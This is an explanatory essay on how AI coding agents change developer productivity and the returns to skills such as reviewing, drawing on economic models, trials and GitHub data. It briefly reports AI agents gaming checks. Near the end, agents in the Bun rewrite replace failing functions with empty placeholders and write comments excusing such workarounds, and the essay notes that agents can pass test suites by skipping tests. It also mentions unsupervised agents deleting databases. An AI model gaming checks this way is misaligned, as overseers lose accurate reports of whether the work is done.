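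Firms may also choose to go without human review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) agrees that human verification is becoming the scarce input, but predicts that once agents outpace human oversight, individual firms will find it rational to deploy unverified systems. Using AI to check AI makes this worse, because the two share blind spots and the check creates false confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases as exceptions, though they concede that nobody has good data on how common unsupervised use is.

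*Workflows and Automation* gives some support to their third bottleneck, understanding. In the paper, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because they need the practice for the tasks it can't. For example, engineers might write code by hand so that they can review an agent's code competently. Automating the first few of these related tasks therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds much more. This reason for writing code by hand lasts only as long as people still have to review agents' code.

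### When the next step goes too

The O-ring example can also show how the value of each skill changes as agents advance. The engineer now has a third task, design, and agents work at a quality of 0.6 on any task they take over. The last three columns show how much output an engineer adds by being 10% better at a single task.

| Who does the work | Output | Better at coding | Better at reviewing | Better at design |
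|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer does all three | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Agent codes | 0.150 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Agent codes and reviews | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Agent does all three | 0.216 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of reviewing skill quadruples when agents learn to code, then falls to zero when they learn to review and design becomes the bottleneck. Leaving aside the agents' rent, an employer would choose the last row only if the engineer cost more than the 0.144 of output the engineer adds. But if agents improved to 0.9 at everything, the engineer would add only 0.081, despite still being the better designer. Pay could therefore start falling well before agents match people. If agents instead reached 0.9 at coding and reviewing but only 0.3 at design, the engineer would add 0.567. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans also acknowledges that once full automation becomes credible,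 the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to the worker improves, which makes the effect on wages hard to predict.

The reversal could also be abrupt. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job disappears only when AI can do all of its core tasks. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job's τ core tasks are independent draws, the probability of this is β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, that is 0.1% when AI can do 50% of all tasks, 35% when it can do 90%, and 90% when it can do 99%. The tasks in a real job are related, so the probability probably rises less steeply at the end. But Imas describes an incentive that could make the change more abrupt. Spending $10 million to automate one task is worth far more when it is the last human task in the job, because the employer then saves the whole salary.

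In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model automation that advances as data accumulates. Even where the economy eventually automates fully, the last human tasks are automated slowly. Wages still stagnate in the long run.

Which of these is closer for software depends on how long agents stay weak at the steps that now hold people back. Their judgement is still weak, but METR's grade for their test designs rose over the past year. They may stay weak at coordination for longer. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models a small economy of coders, writers and coordinators. The coordinators are the worst at both coding and writing and would earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 inside a firm because they make six specialists more productive. AI is still poor at coordination. The paper cites tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87%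 of tasks, and reports that OpenAI's researchers still find it hard to make thousands of agents divide the work on mathematical problems.

Engineering managers and technical leads would keep a high return for as long as that holds. But copies of one model can share their complete working state, which people can't. Imas and colleagues work out what follows if agents become so good at coordinating that every extra agent makes the rest more productive. In their scenario, large firms staffed mostly by AI undercut firms staffed by people, and human employment in the industry can drop suddenly. They present this as a consequence of their assumptions, not a forecast. An engineer's pay can then fall even though AI has made the engineer more valuable to their current employer, because competition puts that employer out of business.

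## Randomised trials of coding assistants

The predictions of task models and bottleneck models depend on how much AI speeds up each step, which randomised trials can estimate. Researchers randomly assign an AI tool to some developers or tasks, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the tool rather than to the kind of person who likes using it.

The trials measure very different outcomes. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using five, and concluded that no simple answer holds across contexts. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments in many occupations and estimated that AI raised productivity by roughly 20 to 60% in controlled settings and 15 to 30% in firms. Over 70% of the experiments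 used simple, well-defined tasks, and novices tended to gain most on simple tasks.

### Autocomplete, from 2022 to 2024

The idea that coding assistants mainly help novices comes largely from trials of autocomplete, which are now out of date as a guide to what the tools can do. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several. GitHub had 95 freelancers write a basic web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot, and those weaker in Python gained most. At Google, 96 developers did a more realistic task in C++, and those with autocomplete and a chatbot were 21% faster, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for skill and familiarity. In that trial, senior developers gained more.

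Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the web server task in GitHub's trial is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code the model learned from.

The largest trials studied developers doing their ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Management Science*) analyses three of them, covering 4,867 developers. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of its participants from September 2022. Accenture offered it to about 60% of 320 developers in South-East Asia, chosen at random, in July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave about 3,000 developers access in random order in autumn 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

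Only 8.5% of the developers invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails the next February raised the figure to 42.5%. Because many developers ignored the offer, Cui and colleagues used its random assignment to estimate the effect on those who took it up. They completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. The offer itself, counting developers who ignored it, raised pull requests at Microsoft and Accenture by 4.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

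Only Microsoft's data included developers' experience. Junior developers who adopted Copilot completed 40% more pull requests, and senior developers 7% more. A gap this large would appear about one time in eight if the tool helped both groups equally. Splitting developers by years at the company gave a similar gap, 39% for newer employees and 13% for longer-serving ones, with similar uncertainty. These results fit Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable catch up, but the evidence is thin.

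More pull requests could also mean smaller or worse ones. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of changes after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a running program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR tested developers who already knew their code very well. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on popular open-source programs. The programs averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, which were among the best in early 2025.

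Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take.

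Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output or with no activity on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They said it lacked the unwritten knowledge of the project that they had built up over years, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. In this group, familiarity with the code made the tool less useful. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

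### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had spread. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

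METR calls this an unreliable signal and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Developers' choice of which tasks to submit can change a trial's estimate a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the eight, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks the real distortion is limited because it involves a minority of developers and tasks, but the people missing from its data are the most enthusiastic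 AI users.

Some of the refusals may be due to METR cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant also completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning developers this way would stop them withholding tasks but would put off even more of those who won't give up AI.

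Refusal can affect estimates of the value of skills as well as the average speedup. If the people who are best at directing agents are also the most likely to refuse, trials will understate the value of that skill.

Surveys avoid the refusals but are again prone to misjudgement. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, midway through the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown, and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

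### Learning something new with AI

All these trials measure how quickly people finish work they mostly know how to do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured what people learn while working. It gave 52 developers 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python but had never used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

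The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower in relative terms, though the gap is often misreported as 17%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. It scored lower at every level of coding experience, including among people who had coded for seven years or more, so beginners weren't the only ones who learned less with AI.

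The gap in quiz scores between the two groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to both groups reading plenty of code, while the group without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes alone. People need the same skill when an agent's code fails. The quiz did not test writing code because, they argue, AI makes remembering exact syntax less important.

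Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people used the assistant. Some people in that group learned about as much as the group without AI.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
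| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows had the assistant write their code, but those in the first row then spent a few minutes asking about the code. The seven who asked only about concepts hit many errors and fixed them on their own. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix errors were the slowest and had the lowest scores.

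These groups are tiny, though, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish causation, and that a quiz taken minutes after the work may not predict long-term skill.

Interviews with junior developers suggest that something similar happens on the job. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 interviews, they had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or choice of library because AI answered those questions. They still asked colleagues about project conventions, business rules and architecture. These are self-reports from a few people, but they are relevant to whether juniors can become seniors without writing routine code. Juniors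 who still ask colleagues about design may keep learning it from them, even as they learn less about why code fails.

### Agents and understanding

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because users of an agent don't even have to think through their questions. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran a related test in which 54 computer science students each built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax. Balepur and colleagues chose this restricted chatbot over a ban on AI partly because people break bans. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group barred from using AI used it anyway.

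The students with the agent finished sooner than those with the chatbot, and their pages met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot. The former agent users did only a little better, although they started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

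Students who reviewed the agent's work carefully, accepting its edits file by file, averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who let edits through by typing the next prompt. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

Before this trial, each student took a web programming test. In the chatbot group, students who scored higher built better pages. In the agent group, test scores didn't predict page quality, because nearly everyone's page was good. In both groups, students with higher scores understood their code better. An employer whose programmers used agents would therefore have reason to pay more for programming knowledge if it needed someone to explain the code or catch errors in it, but not if it looked only at the finished page.

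The study was small and used a toy task, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far less capable than the models of late 2026. A better model would probably make the finished pages even more alike, and would give students less reason to read the code.

### Maintaining and reviewing code

If AI users understand their code less, that code might be harder to maintain. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the rest, and the quality of their work didn't differ significantly.

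This is consistent with the student trial. The second developer in Borg and colleagues' trial had written none of the original code, so they had to work it out from scratch whether or not AI had helped write it. The students lost an advantage that people usually have when they work on code they wrote themselves. If that's right, AI harms a team most when the person who directed it also has to fix the code later. Borg and colleagues' trial also predates the widespread use of agents, which write much more code at a time.

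Trials of code review have mostly tested tools that help reviewers. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a trial of an AI review assistant with over 200 engineers, run by the people who built it. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that reviews in the trial took 23% less time per pull request and 40% less per line of code. Neither figure shows whether the faster reviewers caught as many mistakes.

AI can also give reviewers more to do. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from autumn 2024 of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. Reviewers who could see the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. The extra time disappeared when the company showed the fixes only to the author of the change.

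*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' attention, fatigue and skill, particularly among junior and mid-level reviewers. This gap in the evidence is important because bottleneck models predict that reviewing becomes more valuable as AI writes more code. Evidence on debugging is also limited, because these trials test it mainly with quiz questions.

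### Why a speedup isn't a return

A trial measures how a tool changes the speed or quality of someone's work on a task. The return to a skill depends on what employers will pay for it, and trials hold constant most of the things that determine this. Researchers assign the tasks, so nobody can hand a junior's work to a senior. They also set the pay, and Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 regardless of performance. Only a few people get the tool, so the price of software doesn't change as it would if everyone had it.

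Employment appears in these trials only as a disruption to the research, not as a measured outcome. Accenture abandoned an additional Copilot trial after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Nothing suggests that Copilot caused the layoff.

A novice can gain the most speed from an AI tool and still lose work to a senior engineer. Suppose a company needs a routine function that either a junior or a senior engineer could write. The junior costs $40 an hour and needs five hours, and the senior costs $100 an hour and needs four. If the junior writes it, the senior also spends an hour and a half explaining the task and reviewing the result. An AI tool then cuts the writing time to two hours for either engineer, a saving of 60% for the junior and 50% for the senior, but the time for explaining and reviewing stays the same. The total cost falls from $350 to $230 if the junior writes the function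 and from $400 to $200 if the senior does, so the senior becomes the cheaper choice.

| | Junior writes, senior explains and reviews | Senior writes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 × $40 + 1.5 × $100 = $350 | 4 × $100 = $400 |
| With AI | 2 × $40 + 1.5 × $100 = $230 | 2 × $100 = $200 |

Suppose a junior developer takes five hours to write a function, a senior takes less, and a coding assistant makes them equally fast. A trial would find that the assistant helped the junior more. But the company would now give the function to the senior, because writing it has become so quick that explaining it to someone else is no longer worthwhile. Demand for the junior's time on it would fall from five hours to none.

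The junior could keep the task if their pay fell from $40 an hour to below $25, if the tool cut the time spent explaining and reviewing from 90 minutes to less than 72, or if the senior had other work valuable enough that the company valued their time at more than $160 an hour. The threshold is that high because delegating a function now saves the senior only half an hour. Without AI, delegating saved two and a half hours, and the threshold was $80.

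The junior could be hired if cheaper software brings in much more work than the senior can handle. A senior working alone can finish 20 functions in a 40-hour week, while juniors can finish almost 27 if the senior only explains and reviews. Whether the junior gets hired depends on how much software customers want, how scarce seniors are and how long it takes to check a junior's work, none of which is measured by a trial of coding speed. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that novices gained most on simple tasks in experiments, while several studies of American firms and online labour markets reported weaker demand for novices.

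## Records of developers' activity

Trials usually stop once someone has written the code, so they can't show how much of a speedup remains after a real project's reviews and releases. Public records can show this because GitHub stores the date and author of every commit, pull request and release on its public projects. Several researchers have used these records to follow developers before and after they started using AI. These comparisons can mislead because developers choose when to start, and people tend to pick up new tools when they are busy anyway.

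### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to early 2026. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them confidential logs of who used each Copilot feature and when. For other companies' tools, they relied on traces in public code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated adoption from a developer's first commit to such a file.

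The study paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous twelve weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. By 2025 many people were using AI without leaving a trace, so comparing adopters with apparent non-users from the same year would have understated the tool's effect. The people who really weren't using AI may also have been unusually inactive, which would have overstated it. The drawback of going back a year is that anything else that sped developers up in the meantime, such as better chatbots, is counted as part of the tool's effect.

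Output jumps at first while people experiment, so Demirer and colleagues rely on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The table shows how much higher each kind of output was in those weeks than the developer's own earlier average. Autonomous agents mark their commits, so the researchers credited that work to the autonomous agents and the developer's other gains to interactive agents.

| Output per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
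|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No figure | +30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when developers add interactive agents, and 180% when they also add autonomous agents. Releases rise by only 30%, a figure that excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish releases. The eightfold increase in code that Narayanan and Kapoor cite comes from interactive agents alone, which raised releases by 20%.

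To check whether the results arose because developers adopted AI tools during busy spells, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, or began using Docker, which packages programs to run on any machine, also committed far more in the first week. In the long run, Pro had no effect and Docker had an effect of 23%, perhaps because Docker itself makes developers faster. Even if busy spells accounted for the whole 23%, that would explain only about a fifth of the 109% effect for interactive agents.

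The release figures are weaker evidence because they cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and most had not. The gain also varied by tool. It was 29% for Claude Code users and about 1% or less for users of Copilot's interactive agent and of OpenAI's agent, Codex. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the people who chose Claude Code may have been more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any tool.

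Practice with a tool seems to matter less than the model behind it. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. The gain showed no such rise among the first users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, whose model stayed the same. If experience with a tool were the main source of the gains, they should have kept growing in both groups.

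More software also reached the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no attention to spare for them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

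This is some evidence against a quick surge in demand for software, but only for consumer apps. Many of these are free, so cheaper development can't lower their price. Programs that companies write for their own use don't appear in app stores.

### How much a faster first step can add

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through six layers, the same six as in the table. At each layer, someone has to combine what came up from the layer below with effort of their own, such as checking that a set of files works together. If the material from below grows by a factor A while the effort stays the same, the layer's output grows by a factor of

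(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the material from below, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and the effort. The closer σ is to zero, the less extra code can make up for missing review.

Suppose that the two count equally, so θ is 0.5, and that σ is 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimate. Then ρ is −3. If code grows 2.8-fold, as commits did, output rises by 24%, since (0.5 × 0.046 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24. If code becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes and output rises by 26%, so a far better code generator could add only two more percentage points. These results are very sensitive to σ, however. Unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75.

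To estimate σ, they used autocomplete, because it helps only with the bottom layer. They chose the values of θ and σ that best reproduce how its effect shrinks from lines of code up to releases, which were 0.75 and 0.25. Given the measured 228% gain in lines, those values imply gains of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in projects (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). The same values imply that unlimited lines of code would raise releases by less than 10%.

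Interactive agents raised releases by 20% and increased files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicted, probably because they also help people with the middle layers. Autonomous agents increased pull requests about twice as much as commits because they open pull requests themselves.

The estimate of 0.25 is rough. The model fits five measurements with two parameters and uses the same two at every layer. It also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who saves an hour of coding can spend it on review, as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism. That developer would finish more than the model predicts. A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, so the gain in finished software could be larger than 30%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

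Even so, it gives a sense of how the value of skills might shift. In the equal-weights example, an engineer who is 10% better than a colleague at either writing code or the later steps produces about 4.5% more. After everyone's code output has grown 2.8-fold, the advantage from writing code better shrinks to 0.4%, while the advantage from doing the later steps better grows to 9.5%. Reviewing, integrating and releasing should therefore become more valuable to employers as long as agents mostly write code. Whether employers pay more for these skills also depends on how many people have them.

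Agents that open pull requests already do part of the work of assembling a change, leaving people to decide whether to merge and release it. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's advice, from an interview with MIT, to make teams smaller and move people to merging, releasing and maintaining software, either by retraining current staff or by hiring. Demirer also expects AI to take over bottlenecks except where they depend on technical or institutional knowledge. On that view, an engineer who knows why the payment system behaves oddly at month-end has a safer job than one who only reads code carefully.

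### Whether AI helps experienced developers more

Demirer's team could see who used a tool but often not which code came from it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026) and three co-authors trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. Most of their human examples came from 2018, before capable AI existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. They applied the program to 5 million functions written between 2019 and 2024 by about 160,000 developers in six countries.

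By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. Daniotti's team compared each developer's output across quarters and found that a rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among experienced developers. Among early-career developers, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Experienced developers, but not early-career ones, also began to combine software libraries in new ways, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

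Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* quotes Daniotti as saying that beginners "hardly benefit at all". This slightly overstates the finding, because the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small gain. The program also mislabels some functions, which biases all the estimates towards zero, so the true gains are probably larger than 3.6% and 6.2%.

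Demirer's team seems to have found the opposite, since interactive agents raised commits most among the least active developers. The table divides adopters into quarters by their activity before adoption. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Activity before adoption | Commits per week | Rise | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
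| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers gain the most in percentage terms because they start with almost no commits, but the most active developers add about fourteen times as many commits as the least active. If employers pay for output, the pay gap between the two groups narrows in relative terms but widens in absolute terms.

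Activity on public projects also isn't the same as experience. An engineer with twenty years of experience who works on private code all week might make one public commit a fortnight, which would put them in the least active quarter. A student who publishes exercises every day could land in the most active. The two studies also cover different tools, since Daniotti's data end before interactive agents spread and the table covers only those agents. AI could help occasional contributors most in percentage terms and still help veterans more than beginners among people who contribute equally often.

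The conflict with the Microsoft trial, in which juniors seemed to gain more from Copilot than seniors, is harder to explain. Daniotti and co-authors suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That advantage should matter more on open-source projects, where strangers review the work, than on the well-defined tasks companies give juniors.

Research on agents also suggests that experience is valuable. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary in the RDEL newsletter, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor, the code editor from METR's first trial, with 8 that didn't. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, the 24 merged 39% more changes a week, and they didn't undo noticeably more of them in the next six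 months. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, after Sarkar allowed for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers had accepted more.

Developers who accept more code may be giving the agent better instructions or checking its work less carefully. According to Plushcap's summary of Cursor's own post about the study, experienced developers more often write a plan before they start coding, which offers some support for the first explanation. A plan tells the agent what to build and gives the developer something to check the result against. The gap is small, however, and accepting more code doesn't necessarily make a developer more valuable to an employer. Experienced developers were slower with AI in METR's first trial, so experience doesn't guarantee a gain.

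### Directing and checking AI

Activity records show what developers produce but contain little about how they spend their day. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional engineers who already used AI assistants whether they spent more or less time on six tasks, from designing to debugging. They received 158 usable responses in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Most said they spent less time on most of the tasks, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. The balance of their work shifted modestly from creating code towards verifying it.

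If people spend less time on nearly every listed task, they must spend more on something else. Vella and Blincoe propose that this is supervisory engineering work, their term for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. It is broader than code review because it includes guiding the AI before and during the work. For example, an engineer might explain that Norwegian invoices must round the total, see the agent start rounding each item instead, stop it, and then check the corrected version.

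The survey didn't list supervision among its tasks, so it doesn't measure how many hours supervision takes. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and online communities, and nobody checked the participants' impressions against logs. METR's trial showed how far off such impressions can be. Many of the survey's participants felt more productive but found the work more tiring and harder to stay absorbed in. That could affect pay if employers have to compensate people for less pleasant work, but the survey has no data on pay.

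Vella and Blincoe also cite a GitHub study with a different finding, that access to Copilot shifted developers' effort from project management towards coding. The two findings can both be true, because GitHub data covers the code people submit, and a developer with an assistant can submit more of it while typing less. Both findings predate the spread of autonomous agents, which leave developers with even less typing and more supervising.

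If the bottleneck models are right, engineers who supervise well should become more valuable, but supervision may not be a single skill. Specifying a task draws on knowledge of the business, catching a mistake draws on programming knowledge, and stopping an agent early requires some sense of where agents go wrong. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students with more programming knowledge tended to understand the agent's code better.

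### When good code stops proving ability

AI can also lower the return to coding skill without making the skill less useful. Developers publish code partly to show employers what they can do, and AI makes it harder to judge a developer's skill from that code.

Suppose half the applicants for a junior job are strong programmers. Strong applicants publish good code 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. An employer who sees good code can be 75% sure that the applicant is strong. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 80%, the employer can be only 54% sure, barely more than the 50% chance before seeing any code. The employer then has little reason to offer more for good code, and strong applicants have a reason to prove themselves some other way.

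Ye (2025) looked for this behaviour in open-source projects run by listed American companies, in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*. Copilot works better in some programming languages than others because its model was trained on more code in those languages. Ye used the languages developers had worked in before Copilot's launch to estimate how much each stood to gain from AI, then compared the top quarter with everyone else.

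Senior developers, meaning those with above-median time on GitHub, responded by coding more. Among developers with high exposure to AI, seniors' coding activity rose about 9.2% more than juniors'. Juniors moved towards creative work. Projects led by highly exposed juniors were more novel than those led by seniors, and judging by the stock market's reaction to new projects, those from highly exposed all-junior teams were worth 14% more. Ye argues that coding no longer distinguished juniors from their rivals, so they turned to original projects, which still did because AI helped less with them. Seniors already had a track record and could just benefit from the speedup.

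Job histories from LinkedIn support this explanation. Highly exposed juniors were 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employer in a given quarter. Among those who moved, the more innovative ones tended to get a higher position and those who only coded tended to get a lower one. Moves within the same company showed no such pattern, and neither did seniors' moves. The difference between internal and external moves makes more sense if new employers were relying on public work to judge people they didn't know, because current employers should also have rewarded creativity if it had become more useful to them. However, internal moves may also respond more slowly.

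Ye's account gives a different reason for the small gains that Daniotti's team found among early-career developers. Perhaps juniors could have produced more code with AI but chose to put their effort elsewhere, in which case counting commits would miss what they gained. The two studies don't fit together perfectly, because Daniotti's team found that only experienced developers were trying new combinations of libraries. But a project with an original idea can still use ordinary libraries.

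Ye acknowledges that showing off is probably more common in public code than in companies' private code. The job histories record changes of position, not pay. The study also covers the autocomplete era, and agents can now build a whole project from a description, so original projects may also be losing their value as proof of skill. Employers would then have to rely more on references, supervised interviews and work experience, which are harder for beginners to get.

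### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program for running and packaging code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is its creator's account of moving 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. It describes in detail what was left for a person to do when agents wrote all of the code and software could check most of it. Sumner worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so the account also advertises his employer's product. The programmer Simon Willison called the rewrite an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents on his blog (Willison, 2026).

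Conditions were unusually good because the old program already specified what the new one should do, and Bun's tests worked on both versions, since they were written in a third language. The tests made more than a million individual checks, and an agent could change some code, run them and learn within minutes whether it had broken something. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

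Sumner first decided to convert Bun to Rust. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because programmers had to release memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes this causes. He chose to convert everything at once because he had once ported a similar program by hand and expected a gradual conversion to create a lot of temporary code. He also chose a literal translation over an elegant one so that his team would recognise the result. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and this discussion became a written guide for the agents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

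During the run he read the agents' output and corrected the process that produced it instead of editing the code himself. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code kept undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. When he asked for code that compiled, they replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. He noticed that they were writing long comments to excuse such workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running, since an agent can make a test suite pass by skipping tests. He read much of the code side by side with the original, but because there were a million new lines, he mainly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching the right mistakes.

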